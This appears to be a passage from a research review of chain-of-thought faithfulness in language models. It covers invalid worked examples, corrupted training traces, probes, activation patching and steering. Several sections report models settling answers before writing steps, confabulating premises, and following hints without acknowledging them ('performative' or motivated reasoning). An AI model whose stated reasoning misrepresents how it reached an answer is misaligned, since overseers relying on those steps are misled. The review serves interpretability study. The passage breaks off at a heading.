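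Suzgun's team confirmed all three mistakes, though the last is more a spelling error than a logical one. Schaeffer and colleagues used valid versions of the examples in their own experiment and got scores close to the published ones on these tasks, so the mistakes seem to have hurt Codex's performance very little.

### Format from the examples, logic from training

Schaeffer and colleagues call the reasoning in their prompts "completely illogical", which is too strong for the Boolean example. That example still gives the correct order of operations, works outwards from inside the brackets, evaluates `not True` correctly and ends with the right answer. A model could learn a lot from these steps while ignoring the remark about English.

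The experiment also tested only Codex and scored its final answers without checking the steps it wrote. Codex may have copied the layout of the invalid examples and filled it with valid logic it had learned in training. In that case, the experiment shows that the logic in the prompt matters little, but not whether Codex needed logic in its own steps.

Wang and colleagues did read the model's steps, which support this explanation. When InstructGPT reached the right answer after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid. They suggest that the examples mainly set the format, while the ability to reason comes from training. They also found that none of the changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on step-by-step solutions to these kinds of questions. They also see a drawback, because a model that writes valid steps after invalid examples has not followed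 part of what the prompt demonstrated.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, compared the effects of errors in the worked example with those of missing content in the model's own steps. GPT-4 had to decode words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With answer-only prompts, it got almost nothing right for most shift sizes. Writing out one decoded letter per line raised its average accuracy to 32%, and putting many errors in the worked example made little difference. When GPT-4 had to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, the improvement disappeared, even if the prompt told it to think of the letter silently.

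GPT-4's own steps were often wrong, though. For common words shifted by 13 places, the most popular version of this cipher, it gave the right answer for 70 words out of 100, but in 55 of those 70 cases the letters in its steps did not spell that answer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 sometimes replaced an unlikely string such as STAZ with a likely word such as STAY, and that it had partly memorised this cipher. So a right answer after an invalid worked example doesn't guarantee that the model's own steps were valid.

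If training supplies the logic, invalid examples should do more harm on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, tested GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. They kept all the correct steps and answers in the worked examples but inserted out-of-place sums such as 5 + 9 = 14. With about six such sums per example, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 6.0%.

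Interruptions alone account for some of that drop. When the inserted sentences were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the five oceans, accuracy fell to 26.6%. The false sums lowered accuracy much more, perhaps because they look like part of the method and GPT-3.5 had no well-learned procedure for base 9 to use instead. This limits what we can conclude from the BBH result, because Codex had probably seen many Boolean expressions in code and so had less need to learn the rules from the prompt.

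### Reasoning models and corrupted training data

Reasoning models don't need worked examples to write steps, but they may copy too much from them. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when an example and a question share wording, these models often copy intermediate steps or even the conclusion. In its main illustration, the prompt contains an example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, followed by a question about divisibility by 22. The model carries the 18 over and concludes that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18.

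That illustration is weaker than it seems. If the number uses each digit once, the digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 does force both sums to be 18. The model may have copied a correct fact without justifying it. Still, such copying would mean that examples can supply content as well as format.

Other experiments put faulty steps into the training data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains of thought written by a reasoning model. They then damaged the chains in various ways and repeated the training. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

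| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct chains | 66.3 |
| Chains that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |

They conclude that the structure of the chains matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about order. The original model's 56.7% suggests that here, too, most of the mathematics came from earlier training. But "minimal" is an overstatement, because randomising 70% of the digits removed 4.3 of the 9.6 points gained from correct chains. Randomising all of them ruined the model, probably because it learned to write random numbers.

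*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models sometimes improved more when trained on model-written chains with wrong answers than on correct solutions written by people. The proposed reason is that the model-written text is closer to what the trained model would write. Many of the steps in those chains may also be right, since one late mistake can make the answer wrong.

Steps can also be useful for training without being as useful to readers. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on DeepSeek R1's long, meandering chains were more accurate than models trained on steps that were easier to verify. Users rated the R1 chains lowest for interpretability.

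A model trained from scratch offers a stricter test, because it has no earlier training to supply the logic. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. The steps were logs of the cells examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. For some models, the researchers swapped the logs between mazes, so each maze was followed by the log for a different maze and then by its own correct path.

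Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 79.9% for models trained with correct logs and 83.3% for models trained with swapped logs. The models trained with swapped logs never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, so they can't have found the path by following the search they wrote. They may have used the extra forward passes for some other computation. Mixing a few swapped logs into correct ones lowered accuracy, which Valmeekam and colleagues take as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning.

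In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, an overlapping team, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), found something quite different on word problems. They trained small models on artificial problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. A program could check every step. In some training sets they scrambled the words and numbers in the opening sentences of the steps, and in another they swapped steps between problems.

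| Steps in the training data | Up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

On problems of familiar length, the model trained on swapped steps got 82% right and the model that wrote no steps got 88%, so the irrelevant steps gave no benefit. On the longest problems, both did little better than the score of about 15% they would get by always answering zero.

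It isn't clear why irrelevant steps helped so much on mazes but not on the word problems. One possible reason is length, since the maze logs often ran to thousands of tokens, while the word problems needed only a sentence per quantity.

The scrambled steps helped even though none of them passed the checker. The checker rejects a whole derivation for one unreadable sentence, but later sentences can still contain correct equations that the model uses. As the scrambling spread, the benefit shrank and then disappeared. Puduppully and colleagues reject the conclusion that chain of thought doesn't matter.

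The model trained on correct steps did not always produce valid ones either. When its answer was correct, its derivation was invalid 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time on problems with 23. About half of those invalid derivations had no visible error in form or arithmetic and could be identified only by comparing them with the problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantity.

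Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably fix this. Valmeekam and colleagues gave their maze models further training that rewarded only correct paths, much as developers reward reasoning models for correct answers. For a model trained with correct logs on mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

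## What happens inside a model as it evaluates a Boolean tree

The experiments on worked examples and training data compare what researchers put into a model with what it writes. Polo, Chun and Chung (2026) studied what happens in between in *Emergent Manifold Separability During Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers the network computes during a forward pass, as it wrote out its evaluation of Boolean expressions.

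### The task and the scores

Each expression is a tree that starts from 32 constants. An "and", "or" or "xor" (True if exactly one input is True) combines each pair of constants, and the results are combined in pairs the same way until one value remains, after five levels and 31 operations. Polo and colleagues used 256 expressions, half of them True and half False.

Every operation has a number, and the model has to work through them in order. Operations 1 to 16 combine the constants, operation 17 combines the results of 1 and 2, and operation 31 gives the answer. The model writes three lines for each operation. Operation 19 might look like this:

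| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Header | Node [19] |
| Logic | `[05] and [06]` → `True and True` |
| Result | `True` |

The model solved operations 5 and 6 more than a dozen operations earlier, so it has to get their values from much further up in the text.

The result of an "xor" always depends on both inputs, so someone who skips inputs that can no longer affect the result has to read more of these trees than of trees with only "and" and "or". If the three operators are equally common, that person reads an average of about 12.9 of the 32 constants, instead of 7.6.

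The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a small model with 32 layers. With written steps, it got 254 of the 256 answers right, or 99.2%. When it had to answer immediately, it scored 59%, just above the usual range for guessing. The theoretical limit on network depth probably doesn't explain the low score, since the trees have only five levels.

Polo and colleagues also ran the task with steps on two other models:

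| Model | Every operation right (%) | Final answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 94.5 | 96.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.4 | 78.1 |

Only 192 of gpt-oss-20b's 256 responses followed the required layout, which may explain part of its lower scores. At least 30 of its correct answers came from responses with a wrong or missing value for at least one operation. Ministral made mistakes in only five derivations, or about one faulty derivation per 1,600 operations.

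### Manifold capacity

At a given token and layer, Ministral's activations are a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Taking the activations at the same place in all 256 derivations, such as just before the value of operation 19, gives 256 points. Polo and colleagues label each point True or False according to the correct value of operation 19 in that expression. The two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates all the True points from all the False points.

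With this many dimensions, separability alone means very little. A line can separate the three corners of a triangle however someone labels them, and a flat boundary can almost always do the same for 256 points in 4,096 dimensions. Manifold capacity therefore measures how few dimensions are enough. (A manifold here is the set of points that share a label.)

Imagine the points casting a shadow on a randomly placed surface with fewer dimensions. If the classes are two compact clusters far apart, their shadows will rarely overlap. If they are two long strips with a narrow gap between them, a flat boundary still separates the points themselves, but most of the shadows will overlap. *N*\* is the number of dimensions at which the classes stay separable in half of these random projections, and the capacity is

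capacity = 2 / *N*\*,

where 2 is the number of classes. Classes that are far apart need few dimensions and so have a high capacity.

For single points with random labels, *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* gives a limit of two points per dimension, which is a useful baseline. At that limit, *N*\* for 256 points would be about 128 and the capacity about 0.016. If ten dimensions were enough, the capacity would be 0.2.

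Polo and colleagues calculate *N*\* without trying out projections. They reverse the sign of every coordinate of the False points, which moves those points to the opposite side of the origin. If the classes were on opposite sides before, all the points are now on the same side. The points span a cone, which contains every sum of them with weights of zero or more. For a random vector **t**, let Π(**t**) be the closest point in the cone. Then

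*N*\* = the average of ‖Π(**t**)‖² over many random **t**,

where ‖Π(**t**)‖ is the distance from the origin to that point. When the classes are far apart, the points bunch together after the reversal, so the cone is narrow and *N*\* is small.

The usual alternative to measuring capacity is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information out of activations. Polo and colleagues object that a probe's accuracy depends on how it is trained, and that probes can score well even on random features. Measuring capacity requires no training. Capacity also differs from probe accuracy because a probe uses every dimension to find the best boundary. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, a neuroscience paper, makes the same distinction between capacity and an optimal decoder with access to all neurons.

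Neither measure shows that the network uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of probes, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using them only to form hypotheses that causal experiments must then confirm. Capacity has the same limitation because the researchers choose the labels, and later layers may ignore the difference between the classes.

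### The rise and fall of separability

Once the model has written "Result: True", its activations will reflect the word "True". Polo and colleagues therefore measured activations at fixed parts of the layout that come before the value, such as the colon after "Result". Most of their results come from layer 20.

The pattern for operation 5, whose result operation 19 needs, would be:

| Moment | Capacity | Probe accuracy |
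|---|---|---|
| Just before the model writes the value of operation 5 | Sharp peak | Peak |
| During operations 6 and 7 | Near the baseline | Still above 90% |
| During operation 19 | Second, lower peak | Second peak |

Capacity begins to rise in layers 13 to 15, at the header and "Logic" lines. By the colon after "Result", it has risen in every layer. During the next operation the early layers still separate the old value, but the separation drops sharply in the middle layers and stays low in the later ones.

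Polo and colleagues call the two states retention and readiness. A value is retained if a probe can still read it, and ready if it has high capacity, meaning it is laid out so that the network can easily use it. They describe the old value as "erased" in one passage, which doesn't fit a probe accuracy above 90%.

They suggest that the model clears away old values to save space. By two common estimates, the 256 points vary along only about ten dimensions at any moment. But space doesn't seem scarce. If each value takes up one direction, as they assume, all 31 would need only 31 of the 4,096 dimensions. A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't need to carry every value forward, because each one stays in the text, where the model can look it up later.

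Their measurements of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, support this. When the model evaluates a parent operation (one that takes earlier results as inputs), it attends unusually strongly to the lines where it solved those inputs. The strength of this attention correlates with the inputs' capacity at that moment (*r* = 0.723). Attention and capacity could both rise simply because the model has reached the parent operation, so blocking the attention would be a better test.

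### Masking the line that names the inputs

The second peak might occur only because the model is about to write the inputs' values again in the "Logic" line. Polo and colleagues tested this with two changes to the layout. In the first, the line named the inputs and the operator, as in `[05] and [06]`, but left out the values. The peak stayed about the same.

In the second, the model replaced the whole expression with a row of asterisks that took up the same number of tokens. The step then contained neither the inputs nor the operator, so the model had to find both in the original question. The inputs' capacity still rose during the parent operation. Accuracy and capacity were both lower for operations near the top of the tree.

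The model could therefore find and combine the right two results without naming them. But it still wrote the result of every operation, so the results of operations 5 and 6 were already in the text when it reached operation 19. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model could manage without written results. When Wei and colleagues replaced the intermediate results with dots, and Prabhakar and colleagues replaced them with asterisks, the benefit of writing steps disappeared.

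The results may be the most important part of the written steps. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to multiply long numbers with written steps. When they removed everything except numbers and symbols from the training steps, the model did about as well. The "Logic" line in the Boolean task explains the step to a reader, but the model may not need it either, at least low in the tree.

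### Eligibility decisions

To test whether the pattern depended on bare logical formulas, Polo and colleagues had models decide whether an applicant met a set of criteria. A short description gives details such as the applicant's age, income, credit score and savings. The model checks these four against thresholds, combines the answers in two pairs with "and" or "or", and then combines the two results. One applicant is 41, earns $63,000, has a credit score of 730 and has $29,500 in savings. He meets all four criteria and is eligible.

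Ministral got every item right for all 256 applicants, both with the usual layout and with asterisks in the three lines that combine results. The two peaks in capacity appeared in both conditions.

A looser prompt let the model write each item as an ordinary sentence, as long as the line began with the item's label. With this prompt, Ministral got the final decision right for 213 applicants and every item right for 197. The peaks remained, and they also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model got every item right for only 111 applicants, so the peaks do not guarantee that a derivation is correct.

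This makes it less likely that the peaks come from the rigid layout alone. But the test is close to the first one, since the model still works through labelled items in a fixed order and the task ends in a tree of three Boolean operations.

### Computation or imitation

Polo and colleagues conclude that the model is actively reasoning as it writes, rather than only imitating the look of a reasoning trace. They also take their results to support the view that the steps cause the answer.

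The first peak is weak evidence for this. A language model chooses its next token by applying a linear formula to the activations of its last layer. If the model nearly always writes the correct value, a flat boundary must separate the Trues from the Falses in those activations just before it does so. Separability would therefore almost certainly rise somewhat at that point, even in a model that had already settled the final answer and was filling in steps to match. At the colon after "Result", the same direction separates True from False for every operation, as expected if the model were only preparing to write one of those two words.

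The second peak is more informative because the inputs' values become separable at the point where they are needed for the calculation, even though the line contains only asterisks and predicting the next word doesn't require it. Polo and colleagues also found that one direction separates the values of left-hand inputs throughout the tree and another separates those of right-hand inputs, which suggests that the model applies the same procedure to every operation. This evidence is still correlational, because they never changed a value inside the network to see whether the result changed too.

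The scores are better evidence that the model uses the written steps to compute the answer. If it had already computed the answer before it began to write, it should have been able to give it immediately, but it scored only 59% when it answered that way. It can't have memorised the derivations either, since there are about 2.7 × 10²⁴ possible trees of this size. It could have memorised the individual operations, because three operators with four combinations of inputs make only 12 cases. A model can therefore learn the layout by imitation, look up one of 12 cases at each step and still compute the value of a tree it has never seen.

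The models had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the main Boolean experiments specified exactly which operation to solve next. With an ordinary BBH prompt, a model has to work out the order itself, so its activations might follow a less regular pattern.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching tests more directly whether a network uses a value. An experimenter runs the model on two versions of a problem, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

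Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to short Boolean problems that models had to answer without writing out steps. In one, A is True, B is False, and the question is the value of `not A or not B`. The second version changes B to True, which changes the answer from True to False. The activations that mattered most were at the given values in the early layers, at the end of the expression in the middle layers and at the end of the question in the late layers.

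They also identified attention heads that seemed to mark boundaries, pass information along or look up the given values. When they disabled the most important heads of each kind in Qwen3-14B, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 53.0%. Disabling randomly chosen heads outside these groups did not lower accuracy. The roles were less distinct in Llama and Mistral models. All these results come from problems the models got right, with at most two stages of reasoning, but they show that a model can evaluate a short expression without writing out any steps.

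A model need not use a single procedure to evaluate a Boolean expression. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines a version of GPT-2 small (2019) trained to evaluate short Boolean expressions perfectly in one pass. A combination of candidate procedures described the model's activations better than any single one did.

The closest causal evidence on written steps comes from other tasks. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to track a sequence of moves by writing down the state after each one. In the simplest case, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which is equivalent to a chain of "xors". In a harder case with 60 possible states, patching showed that the late layers combined the current move with the last written state. Most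 of the active neurons in the last of these layers each responded to one particular resulting state. The models were trained only on this kind of task, using correct steps, so a general-purpose model may work differently.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied general-purpose models on short arithmetic problems, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the steps, and the researchers trained a probe for each variable at every token and layer. Before the steps began, the best probe predicted B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9% of the time. Six of the nine models had nearly the same score for A, so those probes had probably learned only which digit was most common. During the steps, the best probes predicted B correctly 100% of the time and A at least 97.4% of the time.

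Patching confirmed that the written steps mattered. Changing the activations at the steps often changed Qwen's final answer, while changing them at the question had little effect. The model also seemed to work out B from scratch. Its activations held partial information about B after it read the question, but patching them at that point hardly affected the value of B it later wrote.

A patch can also disrupt a calculation without showing what the model was using. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this problem by predicting the specific wrong answer each patch should produce. Their problems were chains of two to six look-ups among invented names. They replaced the activations at one written step with those from a run in which that step gave a different name, and counted only cases where the model's answer changed to the one implied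 by that name.

Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were inserted at a random place. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 54.8% of cases, and its rate fell from 68.4% on problems with two look-ups to 29.7% on problems with six. So the smaller model relied less on its steps as the problems got longer.

For comparison, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the written name and let the model continue from there. Qwen3-4B then gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the answer depends on the steps. The patch may instead understate it, because it changed only one layer at a time. The layers below still held the original name, which the model could read when it wrote the later steps.

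## Answers settled before the steps are written

On short arithmetic problems, Kudo and colleagues used probes and found almost no trace of the final answer before the model began its steps. Many BBH questions are less like arithmetic. For example, someone who follows football can tell at once whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible, and a model might too. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether five small models had formed an answer before writing their first step.

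### Reading the answer before the first step

The models were two versions of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All were trained to follow instructions, but none was a reasoning model. After seeing four worked examples with steps, they answered two-option questions from four tasks. Two of these, Sports Understanding and a version of Logical Deduction, have counterparts in BBH. In this version of Logical Deduction, the models had to judge whether one statement fits the clues. In Anachronisms, which comes from the larger BIG-Bench collection, they had to judge whether a sentence puts something in the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In Social Chemistry, they had to judge whether an action is socially acceptable.

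Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon. They let the model write its steps and answer 500 questions, then compared the activations from questions it went on to answer "yes" with those from questions it answered "no":

**w** = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no".

This is a difference-of-means probe. For a new question, its score is the cosine of the angle between the activations and **w**, and a high score predicts "yes". The probe predicts the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It can't do this by predicting a letter, because the order of options A and B was random.

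The measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The table shows the results on 500 new questions, using the best layer for each model, next to the average improvement in accuracy from writing steps.

| Task | Average gain from steps (points) | AUC across the five models |
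|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction | 9.7 | 0.69–0.88 |
| Sports Understanding | 9.4 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social Chemistry | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out the answer while writing the steps on Logical Deduction, but mostly before writing them on the other tasks. The contrast between Logical Deduction and both Anachronisms and Social Chemistry supports this. Sports Understanding fits less well, because the steps helped almost as much as they did on Logical Deduction even though the probe did much better than it did there.

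Within Logical Deduction, the expected pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from steps and had the highest AUC (0.88), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest (0.69). A low AUC may sometimes mean only that the model's answers are erratic. Gemma 2 2B got 62% of these questions right with steps, and no early signal can predict an answer that is partly a guess.

On Anachronisms, steps raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 75% to 87%, but its AUC was 1.000, so the activations before the steps already separated its eventual "yes" answers from its "no" answers. The steps are therefore very unlikely to have supplied missing information. The answer-only prompt had different instructions and no reasoning in its examples, which may explain the gain. A higher score with steps is not always evidence that the model computed its answer in them.

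The probe may detect something more general than an answer. When Cox and colleagues translated **w** into the model's vocabulary, the closest words for Anachronisms included "impossible". They think the probe picks up general concepts such as implausibility, which amount to an answer once applied to a particular question. This makes sense for the iPhone at Iwo Jima, where noticing the clash is nearly the whole task, but there is no equivalent shortcut for working out the order of several objects.

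### Steering the model to the opposite answer

To test whether **w** affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + *α***w**.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This technique is called activation steering. The researchers applied it to questions the model had answered correctly, always pushing towards the wrong answer, and increased the strength until the model stopped giving readable answers.

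Any large enough disturbance will change some answers, so the researchers also steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to **w**. These changed up to about half the answers, as expected if the model was guessing between two options. Steering along **w** changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where the random vectors changed fewer answers.

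One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, the model began from a true premise and correctly judged the sentence implausible. With steering at *α* = 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and judged the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the model states a false premise from which the new answer follows.

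In other cases, called non-entailment, the premises stay true but don't support the answer. When asked whether limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, a steered Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest and papayas cost more, then concluded that the statement was implausible.

Many of the steered chains combined confabulation with non-entailment. Cox and colleagues had another language model classify the chains, then rechecked a random sample of 200. In that sample, 47 had originally been labelled as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. The other five were labelled sound, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong. The share with both faults grew with the strength of the steering, so much of the effect at high strengths may be general damage to the steered model's reasoning.

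Cox and colleagues infer from the cases of non-entailment that the answer can bypass the steps, because if steering worked only by changing what the model wrote, the new answer should follow from the new steps. But they steered at every token, including those of the answer, so they may have pushed the model towards writing "yes" or "no" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the final sentence. Without that test, the experiment shows that **w** can influence the answer, but not that a decision made before the steps normally does.

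### A leaning or a fixed decision

Cox and colleagues also replaced the steps with an ellipsis and had the model answer straight away. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. The two exceptions were both in Sports Understanding, where 52% of answers changed for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They conclude that the answer usually doesn't depend on the steps.

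The figures understate how much the model needs the steps. Each pairing used only 50 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the test excluded questions where its steps led to a wrong answer. With two options, a model that no longer knows the answer will still guess correctly half the time. A change in 20% of answers could therefore mean the model was guessing on 40% of the questions.

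The ellipsis itself can also lower accuracy. Gemma 2 9B got 78% of the sports questions right with an ordinary answer-only prompt, so removing the steps alone should have lost it at most about a quarter of its correct answers, but it lost half.

Even when a model's answer could be predicted almost perfectly before it wrote any steps, the steps could still change it. On Anachronisms, replacing them with misleading ones changed between 52% and 78% of answers, depending on the model.

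*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports what may be a natural example of a model leaning toward one answer and then giving another. On the puzzle about walking or driving to a car wash, Qwen3-8B recommended walking, the wrong answer, in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo passed its activations to a second model trained to answer questions about them. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the second model output "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk", but also in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated text, it output "walk" only 17% of the time.

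Jo suggests that the model defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this. With six runs, it is just as possible that the second model was detecting something other than the decision. Its results depended on how the question was worded. It detected "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 when asked an open question about what the answer would be, even though the recommendation had already begun.

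### Reasoning models before they start to reason

The one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, gpt-oss-20b, behaved differently. Its AUC was above 0.9 on Anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks, and steering changed its answers barely more than random vectors did. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models rely more on what they write.

The steering method may be part of the reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left gpt-oss-20b out of their own steering experiments because the model sends each token through only some parts of the network. They say this calls for a different technique. They steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with more success.

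These models had to decide whether to call a software tool. A linear probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.90 on both test sets. Its predictions got worse early in the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. Steering at the strongest setting reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, test set and direction, while steering at that setting with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

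One user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. As in the Messi example, the steps changed to fit the answer.

Some reasoning models therefore lean strongly toward an answer before they write the steps. But it is often obvious from the prompt whether a suitable tool exists, so this task is more like Anachronisms than a long calculation.

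Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether early activations predict that a model will follow a hint. Three models, including Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. If the hint made the model switch to that option, Mirtaheri and Belkin classed its steps as motivated reasoning. Using only chains that didn't mention the hint, they trained probes on the activations before the first step. The probes predicted motivated reasoning with average AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82.

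That is well above chance, but the outcome is far from settled. The probes may also have detected the model's uncertainty about a question, which would make it more likely to follow a hint. Hints changed models' answers least often on algebra problems and more often on questions of everyday knowledge, so having a procedure to follow seems to offer some protection.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the steps, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin interpret this as the model returning to the hint when it answers. But in two of the three models, probes at the end also recovered the hint when the model had rejected it, so recovering an option does not show that the model chose it.

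### When the answer stops changing

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, so it could settle on an answer well after it starts and well before it stops. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, in three ways:

- A probe predicted the final answer from the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
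- Another language model read the text so far and named the answer it was heading towards, if there was one.

If the first two methods find the answer long before the reader can, the model is writing as though undecided after its answer is settled. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the chain went on. A difference near zero means both rose at about the same rate.

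| Model | MMLU (easier) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. This contrast is much weaker for gpt-oss-120b. The measure compares only rates of improvement, so it could be zero even if the probe stayed well ahead of the reader throughout.

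In one easy example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to option B before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On another question, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed around when the model's reasoning brought up a difference between two versions of Python.

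In 215 of 522 chains on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These chains contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations and changes of direction per step as the others. Boppana and colleagues therefore think these shifts usually reflect real uncertainty. They couldn't establish whether the change in the activations comes before or after the words.

Their probe combined activations from every token so far and was right 88% of the time. A probe that used one token at a time, as Cox and colleagues' did, was right 32% of the time. During long reasoning, the answer apparently isn't available at every token, so failing to find it at one token doesn't show that the model hasn't settled on one.

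In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer, and measured its confidence in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence where confidence rises most from the previous cut. On a set of mathematics problems, the largest rise in gpt-oss-20b's chains was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so its answers tended to form suddenly.

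The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. The model mattered more than the difficulty of the questions, unlike in Boppana and colleagues' results. Differences in the samples may explain some of this discrepancy. Scalena and colleagues kept only chains where the model had been wrong without steps and much less confident in the right answer, which removes the easy recall questions where the steps look most performative. Cox and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their deletion test, keeping only correct answers, many of which the model could have given without steps.

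In these chains, the steps up to the boundary changed the model's answer from a wrong one to its final one, so an early boundary doesn't show that the model had its answer before it started. The decisive sentence may often be the one that completes the calculation, with the rest of the chain used to check it.

Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effect on the answer, but their own test suggests a weaker claim. When they altered half the numbers after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, 28% of the answers changed. When they altered half the numbers before the boundary, 73% changed, but in that condition they also removed the rest of the chain, so the model had no later text from which to recover.

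The point at which an answer settles can also be identified only in hindsight. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between an answer being available at some point and staying correct from then on. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning tokens on a hard set of questions came after its answer had stopped changing. But stopping the model as soon as three successive checks gave the same answer lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, because its answer would sometimes have changed later.

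### Is the probe reading the answer or the next word?

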